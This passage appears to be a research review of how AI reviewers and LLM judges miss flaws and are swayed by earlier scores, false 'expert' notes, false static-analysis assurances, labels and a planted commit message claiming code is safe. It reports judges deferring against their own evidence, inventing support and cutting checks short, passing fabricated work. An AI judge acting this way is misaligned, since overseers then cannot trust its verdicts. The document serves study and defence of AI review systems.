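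This looks a lot like a radiologist noticing a faint fracture but reporting only the more obvious findings. In eye-tracking terms, it would be a decision error. But this doesn't yet show satisfaction of search, because the researchers didn't test whether the review would mention the planted error once the paper's other weaknesses were removed. The model might have omitted the overstatement as too minor even without them.

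The other misses had different causes. In about half of the misses where the planted error was a changed result, the reviewer had not checked the number against the relevant table or figure. Its search was incomplete in those cases, whether or not other findings caused that. Some of the hardest cases reversed cause and effect, so that "A causes B" became "B causes A." Both statements can sound plausible, and the reviewer may not have been able to tell which one the experiment supported.

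A system can also find a flaw and then lose it when merging its findings. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) traces one missed vulnerability to this step. A limit on the number of comments has a similar effect. Two of the systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) return only their five to ten most important comments on a paper, so a planted error may be missing because it ranked too low. In FLAWS, about half of GPT 5's successes were outside its top three choices, so a report limited to three would have omitted them.

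The prompt can also shorten the list of errors a model reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages with three to seven language errors. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. The GPT and Claude models' counts differed by 3.3 to 3.7 errors on average between these versions, almost the full difference of four. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed.

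In one passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors when the prompt gave no number and only two when the prompt gave a low number. It evidently left out points it would otherwise have reported, some of which were probably wrong. A longer list isn't necessarily better. In another passage, GPT-4o found one genuine error, but when the prompt said there were six, it kept that one and invented five more. Yang therefore recommends checking which errors a model has found, not just how many.

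#### The model stopped looking

Direct evidence that a model stopped looking is harder to find, except when an agent's log shows that the agent never opened the relevant file. If the whole program is in the prompt, "stopped looking" can only mean that the model ended its analysis or its list before considering whether the password was a flaw.

Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models such as GPT-4 struggled to find the errors planted in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. The papers were the same, so inability doesn't explain all the misses. The models may have detected some of the missed errors but left them out as unsuitable for a general review.

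Having more to check in one review can also lower accuracy, even if the model doesn't stop early. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models checked an agent's record less accurately as the number of rules increased. A security reviewer with 25 types of weakness to consider may therefore overlook the password because the task is long, even before it has found anything.

In the file-storage example, a baseline and a log could separate these causes. Suppose 40 of 100 reviews fail to report the password when both flaws are present, and 20 of 100 fail to report it when it is the only flaw. About 20 of the 40 misses would then have happened anyway, and the other 20 would be due to the bounds check. Now suppose the model's notes mention the password in 15 of the 40 misses, but in none of the 20 misses when it is the only flaw. In most of the extra misses, the model would then have found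 the password but left it out of the review, so telling it to search for longer would do little to recover them.

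## Does an earlier verdict or score pull an AI reviewer towards it?

Many AI reviewers receive an earlier verdict along with the work, as Cloudflare's coordinator does when a programmer resubmits a change. Two studies from 2026 gave models a worthless earlier verdict, a random score in one and a false note from an "expert" in the other. In both, the earlier verdict changed many of the models' own verdicts.

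### A random earlier score

For *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The answers came from tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, five of each. Every model graded every answer under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria.
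- The prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- The prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, which the prompt presented as a genuine score. The researchers kept it below 4 because they had in mind a workflow in which answers that pass aren't reviewed again.

The researchers tested four settings for the randomness of the model's output, making 100 calls for each combination of model, answer, condition and setting. Of the 192,000 calls attempted, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table shows how results with the earlier score differed from results with only the answer.

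| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant, since the scores from two of the strongest models in the test moved the most. The experiment used only 20 answers, so its figures are precise for those answers but may not hold for others. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

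The effect was weakest on code review, where the average score fell by 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of task. This is only mildly reassuring for software companies, because the judges graded just five answers to code-review tasks and did not search programs for flaws themselves.

#### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

If an earlier score simply pulls the new one towards it, an earlier score of 1 should lower the grade more than an earlier score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this by looking at the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to each digit just before it wrote a grade. They chose a creative-writing answer on which the model had shown a large effect.

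Without information about an earlier review, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a 93% probability and the digit 4 a 7% probability. When the prompt included an earlier score, nearly all of the probability moved to 4. The shift was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, which the researchers call a threshold-like pattern.

The pattern may not be common. The smallest Llama model showed a weaker version of it, while the two larger ones hardly reacted. GPT-4.1 itself behaved differently on a summary, where its grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

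It is also unclear which part of the prompt caused the drop, because the prompts with an earlier score also included an attempt number and had a different layout from the prompts that only described the answer as a revision.

#### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

The researchers tried two remedies on that summary. In one, they required GPT-4.1 to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before grading it. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores and ended the warning with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment."

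Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning reduced the total effect. The earlier score lowered the grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning did stop the grade from rising and falling with the earlier score, so GPT-4.1 may have ignored the number but still treated the answer as one that had failed before. The test covered one model and one answer, so it can't show that such remedies never work.

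The warning worked better on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those errors when it didn't see the old label but only 25 when it did, a 48% drop.

For the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had got 167 of these right on its own, and it changed 17 of them (10.2%) to the wrong label in the prompt. With the warning, it changed 7 of 163 (4.3%), and its overall accuracy was the same with and without the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, it changed 20 of 149 (13.4%).

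These figures measure only the harm from wrong labels. The researchers never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, so we don't know how many of its errors correct labels would have fixed. On its own, GPT-4.1 labelled 215 of the 441 samples correctly, and the old classifier labelled 219 correctly. The classifier's labels were therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own, and giving them some weight would have been reasonable.

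### A false note from an "expert"

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges resist a false verdict when they can check the facts for themselves. Four models had to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. They were given the full record of the agent's work and tools to examine the results, for example by running code, querying a database or opening files.

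The records came from five data sets. Three belong to AJ-Bench, a benchmark for judges of this kind, and cover databases, file systems and web research. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line, and SWE-Bench-Verified, in which they fix bugs in real software projects. Automatic checks had determined which tasks the agents had really completed.

Each judge first reviewed a record three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then reviewed it three more times with a note in the prompt that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict "with confidence." The main measure was

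harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong with the note ÷ all verdicts that were correct without it.

The helpful flip rate is the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected. The table combines the counts from all five data sets.

| Judge | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy without → with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% → 62.3% |
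| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% → 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% → 75.1% |

Brown and colleagues report harmful flip rates of up to 40%, which matches Opus 4.7's average across the five data sets. Rates for individual models and data sets range from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software bugs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases. Sonnet's resistance may come partly from favouring its own work, because it was also the agent whose work the judges reviewed on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench-Verified.

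Some verdicts would have changed without any note, since a judge that votes two to one may vote the other way next time. The researchers didn't repeat the reviews without a note to measure this, but they tested a much weaker note, whose writer admitted having "only skimmed" the record. It flipped 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note, so chance probably explains only a small part of the effect.

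All four judges were also more likely to follow the note when it was right than when it was wrong. So their own evidence still seems to have mattered, although the cases they first got wrong may just have been less clear.

#### Wording, source and position

The researchers used a different task to test what makes a note persuasive. Sonnet 4.6 received records of failed tasks and had to mark which of seven or nine types of error each one contained. According to the note, every type was present. If the model marked two of seven types without the note and four with it, the note had added two of the five remaining types, or 40%.

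| Source named in the note | Remaining error types added |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier AI judge | 38% |

Confident wording made a large difference too. When the note came from an automated checker, the judge added 62% of the remaining error types if the note said "definitely" and 22% if it said "possibly". Notes that asked the judge to check for the errors had less effect (22–24%) than notes that presented them as fact (46–65%). The expert's note also had more effect when it was placed among the judge's main instructions (77%) than at the end of the agent's record (43%). There was no trusted list of errors for these records, so some of the added errors may have been real.

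In the pass-or-fail experiment, a note claiming failure was more misleading than one claiming success on four of the five data sets. For web research, the rates were 53% for claims of failure and 14% for claims of success. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, where the rates were 21% and 36%.

#### How the judges went wrong

To find out why verdicts flipped, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's review with its earlier review of the same record. The panel sorted the harmful flips into three types.

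In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customers to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the agent had followed the rules, but still marked the work as a failure, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Hallucination is when the judge invents support for the note. For example, another agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge found every file in the right place, but then decided that the official check would probably look in a different directory, even though its own commands had shown that the files were in the correct one.

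In under-investigation, the judge stops checking at the first sign that fits the note. For example, one agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the real employees and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, dismissed the invented data as a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

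Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Claude Opus and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet. (The paper gives the Opus version as 4.6 beside the 75% figure but as 4.7 in its flip counts and settings.) GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B more often invented support or stopped too soon.

Three people also classified 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The panel had labelled 26 of these flips as hallucination and the people only nine, so the panel probably overstated how often judges invent evidence.

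The Claude judges' errors mostly resemble the second of Alberdi's explanations for misses on unmarked mammograms, in which readers notice something but dismiss it.

This helps to explain why more investigation didn't protect the Claude judges. Finding more evidence won't much help a judge that has already found the right evidence and overrules it. In the database case, the judge confirmed that the rows were correct, then ran extra checks to reconcile this with the expert's claim. For both Claude models, harmful flips were slightly more common in longer reviews (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while for the other two judges they were less common. These correlations don't show that longer searches made the Claude judges worse, because nobody controlled the length of the reviews, and difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

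#### What the remedies cost

The researchers tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first was a guard instruction, a line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The second required specific evidence for each requirement. The third was a page of advice drawn from the judge's past mistakes, and the fourth was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that lacked a specific observed fault.

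| Remedy | Harmful flips, before → after | Helpful flips, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Guard instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Evidence for each requirement | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Advice from past mistakes | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Second pass over failing verdicts | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The remedies that prevented the most harm also removed the most help, though not all of that help was worth keeping. Across the four judges, the panel attributed 33% of helpful flips to a new and decisive check, 38% to rereading the same evidence, and 29% to simply deferring to a note that happened to be right.

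Whether the guard instruction is worthwhile depends on how reliable the earlier verdicts are. Suppose a judge working alone judges 750 of 1,000 records correctly. If every note contradicts the judge, as in the experiment, the notes turn 135 correct verdicts wrong and 75 wrong verdicts correct, a net loss of 60 correct verdicts. With the guard instruction, those numbers fall to about 38 and 30, a net loss of about eight.

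If the notes are right 90% of the time, whether or not the judge is right, they contradict 75 of its correct verdicts and 225 of its wrong ones. At the same flip rates, the notes cause about 14 harmful flips and 68 helpful ones, a net gain of 54. With the guard instruction, there are about four harmful flips and 27 helpful ones, so the net gain falls to 23. An instruction that protects a judge from bad notes would then remove more than half the benefit of good ones.

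### Anchoring, obedience or testimony?

In the strict sense, anchoring is the influence of an uninformative number on a judgment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The average estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. An earlier judge's score is different because it normally carries some information about the work.

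Language models show anchoring in the strict sense. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about the number on a slot machine before factual questions. For comparison, they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. In all four small models they tested, high numbers raised the estimates and low numbers lowered them, by 2% to 20% of the range of possible answers.

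But irrelevant numbers seem to influence stronger models less. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found that such numbers clearly affected answers to 68% of questions for a very small Llama model, 13% for GPT-4o and 5% for the reasoning model Qwen3. When the researchers first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, which makes the number seem relevant, they found an effect on 37% of questions for GPT-4o and 33% for Qwen3. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant number for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much of the pull is anchoring in this sense. The threshold-like pattern also doesn't look much like anchoring, since an anchor of 1.0 should lower a grade more than one of 3.9.

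(The word has yet another meaning in *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), where an anchor is a sentence in a model's own reasoning on which its conclusion depends.)

Another possibility is that the judge treats the note as an order. This would fit the strong effect of notes placed among the judge's main instructions. The weak effect of asking the judge to check for errors is also consistent with this explanation, because a judge that checks and finds nothing has followed the instruction. A better test would compare the effect of the expert's verdict with that of a direct order to fail the work.

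The third possibility is that the judge uses the earlier verdict as testimony, meaning evidence from someone who may know something. This can be reasonable. Let c be the judge's confidence in its own verdict and r the share of cases that the expert gets right. If their errors are independent and the expert is equally reliable on good and bad work, the probability that the judge is right after the expert disagrees is

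c(1 − r) ÷ [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r].

Under these assumptions, the judge should change its verdict only if the expert's reliability is higher than the judge's confidence. If an expert who is right 90% of the time disagrees with a judge that is 80% confident, the judge's chance of being right drops to 31%, so it should defer. If the judge is 99% confident, its chance of being right is still 92%, so it should keep its verdict. In the customer database case, the judge was 99% confident without the note, so deferring made sense only if the expert was right more than 99% of the time. However, a model's stated confidence may be inaccurate, and the prompt didn't include the expert's reliability.

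Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide the best evidence that models respond to testimony. They gave four recent models questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models accepted the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models sided with the source more often. The results changed little when only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer, which is evidence against a wish to please the user being the main cause.

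Their results also suggest that the trade-off between preventing harmful flips and allowing helpful ones isn't specific to the guard instruction. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 21% of users' claims, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also accepted only 27% of claims from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the claims in this test were correct. After the researchers disabled 1,000 internal weights that contributed to deference to users in two smaller models, those models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

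Models may respond to how reliable a source seems but still weigh it poorly. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to spot citations of documents that newer ones had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 from the texts alone, but only one when an incomplete record listed the old documents as still in force. When the prompt described the same record as an unverified note, Gemini caught 18. But it also raised false alarms that the record had previously prevented, on documents for which the record was correct. Gemini seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than comparing the two case by case.

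These experiments suggest that capable models mostly treat an earlier verdict as testimony and often give it too much weight. Three changes to the prompt would test this in a reviewer. Replacing the score with an irrelevant number would measure strict anchoring. Telling the reviewer that the score was random should remove the effect if the reviewer is using the score reasonably. Varying the stated accuracy of the earlier judge would show how much more weight, if any, the reviewer gives to better sources. *BASIL* (2025) offers a standard for this last test by comparing a model's probability after new evidence with the one that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own starting probability.

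A reviewer's explanation may not show whether an earlier verdict or score influenced its decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. They measured changes in the explanations separately from changes in the verdicts, because a label can alter the reasons a judge gives even when its choice stays the same.

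### From a verdict to a missed flaw

Neither Kapetanovic and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues measured whether a judge missed a second flaw. Scores don't show this, because a judge can change a program's score from 4 to 3 and still list the same flaws, or keep the score and leave one out. The closest result is Sonnet's marking of error types, since Sonnet had to return a list. But the note named every type on that list, so there was no error left for the judge to find without a hint.

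The random scores were all failing ones, and they made judges harsher. False claims that the work is complete are more worrying for missed flaws. They flipped between 5% and 36% of correct failing verdicts to passes, depending on the data set. But wrongly passing a whole task is a different error from reporting the missing bounds check and overlooking the password.

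## What happens when a tool tells the reviewer that one item is safe or faulty?

The expert's note that Brown and colleagues gave their judges was a general claim that a task had failed or succeeded. Each note from a static analyser concerns a particular operation, so a reviewer can compare the note with the code. The note can still be wrong. A false assurance is a wrong note that something is safe or that a check is in place, and a false alarm is a wrong note that something is faulty or missing. In experiments by Liu and Gao, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

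### Six sets of notes on the same code

The experiments used 916 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security flaws in C and C++ programs. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and the same function after programmers patched it. A reviewer that can identify the flaw should label the first version vulnerable and the second safe.

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array or freeing memory, it lists what the code guarantees and what it doesn't. They then had models audit the same functions under six conditions:

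- no notes
- all of the analyser's notes, which were true
- only the true notes about operations that the patch affected
- only true notes that raised concerns about other operations
- false assurances that the missing check was present (vulnerable versions only)
- false alarms that a check was missing (patched versions only)

A careful reader could tell that the false notes were wrong by reading only the function. According to one note, line 12 checked whether a number was negative, but line 12 was only a return statement.

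The study covered eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits, though only some of the models ran under all six conditions. True notes made little difference. Showing all of them raised accuracy by about 2 points for the two configurations tested, and showing only the relevant ones raised it by 4 to 6 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao measured the harm from false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations in the same function. A comparison with no notes would also have measured the effect of drawing attention to an operation, which any note does, whether or not it is true. In the file-storage program, a true note about line 40 would be that nothing guarantees the file name will fit. A false assurance would be that line 38 checks the name's length. Both notes draw attention to line 40, so any consistent difference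 in the model's verdicts comes from what the notes claim about it.

### Assurances mislead more than alarms

The table shows the results for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
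| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

DeepSeek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions with false assurances that it had caught with true notes, while the reverse happened for only one. DeepSeek-v4-pro's drop was about as large but not significant, because it audited only 29 of these functions. Detection fell significantly for four of the seven models tested later, by 19 points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max.

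False alarms often had the opposite effect to the one they would have had if the models had believed them. DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-flash cleared significantly more patched functions when a note wrongly claimed that a check was missing than when the note was true. The models typically went to the operation, found the check and dismissed the note as a false positive. This comparison doesn't show that a false alarm is better than no note.

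The 19-point drops come from one set of 83 vulnerable functions, and the effect varied between samples. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected on that set but dropped 11 points on a later one. When the researchers pooled the sets for the two models tested most, false assurances lowered detection by 8 points for each. They chose to pool the sets after seeing the data, but 8 points is probably a better guide to the usual effect than 19.

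Accuracy alone can also hide a model's reaction to the notes. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable can't move much further in that direction after a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe with false assurance) − P(safe with true notes)] − [P(vulnerable with false alarm) − P(vulnerable with true notes)].

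The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers patched ones. Suppose a reviewer calls 25 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when the notes are true and 36 when they are false assurances. The first bracket is then 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. Suppose the reviewer also calls 33 of 100 patched functions vulnerable when the notes are true and 21 when they are false alarms. The second bracket is then 0.21 − 0.33 = −0.12, so A is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. If the reviewer had followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero.

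Across the first four configurations, A averaged 0.03 − (−0.10) = 0.13. Because the researchers had devised the measure after seeing those results, they wrote down a prediction before running seven new models, though they published it only after collecting the data. A averaged 0.16 across the new models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes and was not affected by either kind of false note.

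### Does an assurance end the search?

The two kinds of note may have different effects because most of the models dispute false alarms more often than false assurances. In its written answers, DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Six of the seven later models also disputed false alarms more often. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often, and when it did, its verdict was almost always right (35 of 37 cases).

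Liu and Gao suggest that the model tends to look for something when told it is missing and to stop looking when told it is present. This resembles one explanation for why radiologists miss cancers that CAD software leaves unmarked on mammograms.

A simpler explanation would be that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, because the reviewer has to establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists. To test this, the researchers asked DeepSeek-chat, in a separate call, to compare each claim with the code.

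| Claim | Share that the model judged false |
|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% |
| False alarms | 79% |
| True guarantees | 2% |
| True concerns | 45% |

The model could therefore refute about three-quarters of the false claims of either kind when asked to check them. It seems to have left most false assurances undisputed during the audits mainly because it didn't check them. False assurances may also be somewhat harder to refute. Among 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the patched versions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable versions.

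DeepSeek-chat separated true guarantees from false ones very well, but it also rejected almost half of the true concerns. Its success against false alarms may therefore come partly from a general scepticism about warnings, which would be a serious problem when the warnings are right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) provides evidence of this problem in a system that sorts an analyser's warnings about Android drivers. A language model prepares the relevant code for testing, and a separate program analysis determines whether the reported error can occur. When the researchers let the model make the final decision instead, the system dismissed some real bugs.

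### Eight ways to present the notes

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to make DeepSeek-chat less likely to accept false assurances. The table shows how much each one changed the model's detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained such assurances.

| Change to the presentation | Set of functions | Change in detection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First | +11 |
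| Remove all assurances and keep the concerns | First | No effect |
| Print the text of each line that a note cites | First | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | First | +18 |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Held-out | +8 |
| Check notes in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | Development | +6 |
| Check notes in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Development | +13 |
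| Check notes in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Final test | +12 |
| Have the model judge the code before seeing the notes | Development | +5 |
| Have the model judge first, then see the checked notes | Development | +6 |

In the first test, rewording the assurances recovered 16 functions and lost one, with a p-value of 0.001 after correction for the number of remedies tested. On new functions, it recovered ten and lost five, which could easily be chance. Luck had probably inflated the first result, because the researchers had picked the best of four remedies using the same functions on which they measured its benefit. After that, they developed remedies on one set of functions and tested the winner once on another.

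The method that worked best was to check the notes in a separate call and show the reviewer the results. In the file-storage program, this call would receive the code and the claim that line 38 checks the length of the name. If line 38 only opens a file, the call would mark the claim as refuted. The reviewer would then see the claim in a list of statements that the code contradicts.

In the final test, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) and didn't change its accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84%, but it caught 5 percentage points fewer vulnerable functions when the notes were true. Neither change was significant. The remedy is promising, but it doubles the number of calls, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one model.

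Showing the reviewer the refuted claims seems to matter. In development, withholding them gave about half the benefit of showing them, perhaps because a reviewer who sees nothing about line 38 doesn't learn that the check is missing. Removing every assurance was even worse, because it didn't help when the assurances were false and lowered detection by 10 points when they were true.

The most puzzling failure is that printing the cited lines didn't help. A false claim about line 12 appeared beside the text of line 12, which contradicted it, but the model still didn't use the contradiction. The failure therefore can't be fully explained by an assurance stopping the model from reaching the relevant code. The model apparently has to treat the claim as an open question before the code in front of it makes a difference.

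Judging the code before seeing the notes did little against false assurances, but it was the only approach that made true notes measurably useful. With all the true notes, accuracy rose by 5 points (p = 0.023). The approach resembles showing CAD marks only after an unaided search. However, the researchers tested it only on the development set, so the gain may shrink on new functions, as the gain from rewording did.

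### A label for the whole function

Some tools give only an overall result. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an automated security analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". They used 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul and tested every function with each label. The table shows how the rates changed when the label went from safe to vulnerable.

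| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged (points) | Patched functions flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Llama 4 | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

Recall and false positives rose and fell almost together for every model. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the label makes a model more or less willing to flag code but doesn't improve its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. In signal detection terms, the label mainly shifts the decision threshold.

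But most of these models could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones even without a label, so a label could do little to reduce that ability. Llama 3.3, for example, flagged 52% of the vulnerable functions and 49% of the patched ones when it saw no label. The prompt also told the models not to write out their reasoning and limited their explanations to ten words. Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning, which gave their models more opportunity to check a note. The volume-knob result may therefore not apply to a reviewer that can examine the code at length and tell the two versions apart.

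GPT 5.2 and Mistral shifted their judgments in the opposite direction from the label. For GPT 5.2, nearly all of the change came from the "vulnerable" label, which lowered recall by 9 points compared with no label. When the prompt instead said whether the code had passed its pre-merge checks, GPT 5.2's judgments hardly changed, but Mistral's followed the result, so a small change in wording can reverse the direction of the effect.

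The explicit labels changed detection by an average of 20 points for flaws that require reasoning about what the program will do, such as a possible division by zero. The average change was 13 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as writing past the end of an array. A plain-text password presumably belongs in the second group.

A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the model found the right flaw. In a separate test, when Shahriar and colleagues attributed the code to a principal security engineer, GPT 5.2 changed nine wrong "safe" verdicts to "vulnerable". It identified the actual flaw in only two of the nine cases and was clearly wrong about it in five.

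Anyone who submits code can attach a label saying it is safe. In a simulated code-review system, the researchers added a commit message (the programmer's description of a change) that falsely listed several analysis tools as having found nothing. With this message, Llama 3.3 changed 67% of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts to "safe", compared with 17% for Claude, 10% for GPT and 6% for Gemini. Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second run anyway, so the smaller figures are weaker evidence that the message had an effect.

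### A stated number of errors

A report may also tell the reviewer how many faults to expect. In ErrorBench, Yang's test of language errors, the stated number was either two above or two below the true number. Between these two conditions, the GPT and Claude models' error counts shifted by 82–94% of the four-error difference, while the Gemini models' counts shifted by about 4–5%.

The high number had an especially strong effect on the GPT and Claude models, which repeated it exactly in 93–100% of their answers. The Gemini models never repeated it, but they still usually reported too few errors, whatever the prompt said.

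Telling the models the correct number of errors didn't help much either. In a version of the test that asked for corrected text, it raised a score for matching the true count by 0.22 on average, but a score for making the right corrections by only 0.04, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The models mostly learned how many errors to list and improved little at identifying them.

Yang doesn't claim this is anchoring in the psychological sense. A prompt stating that a text contains exactly six errors may work as an instruction to list six. The practical risk is similar either way. If a tool's summary of the file-storage program reads "one issue found", a reviewer may list the missing bounds check and consider the job done.

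### Why might false alarms mislead judges of whole tasks?

False assurances did the harm in Liu and Gao's experiments, but false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success on four of the five data sets in the expert-note experiment. The results may differ because a reviewer can check a specific claim immediately. A reviewer can reject a false alarm about line 40 as soon as it finds the check. The expert's note claimed only that the agent had left some requirements unmet. To refute that, a judge would have to confirm that the agent had met every requirement, and might still worry that it had misread one.

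A false claim that a whole task succeeded is easier to refute, because one unmet requirement disproves it. A false assurance about a single operation may also be easy to refute, but the reviewer has little reason to try.

This is a hypothesis, since no experiment has varied only how specific a false note is. Some evidence fits it. The exception in the expert-note experiment was the set of software bugs, where false claims of success did more harm. Brown and colleagues suggest that passing tests in the agent's record may have protected judges from false claims of failure, but they also mention that the models may have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

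The results for whole-function labels fit this pattern too. Labeling a function "vulnerable" raised false positives by 18 points for Llama 3.3 and about 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with no label. In Liu and Gao's study, false alarms about a particular operation tended to have the opposite effect. Both studies used functions from PrimeVul, but their models and prompts differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

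Some of the judges in the expert-note experiment checked the work, reached the right conclusion and deferred to the expert anyway, which is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. The note's supposed source may therefore matter as much as how easy its claim is to check. A direct test would give the same judge two false claims of failure from the same expert, one that customer 57 is missing from the database and one that some requirement is unmet. If the hypothesis is right, the first should mislead the judge less often.

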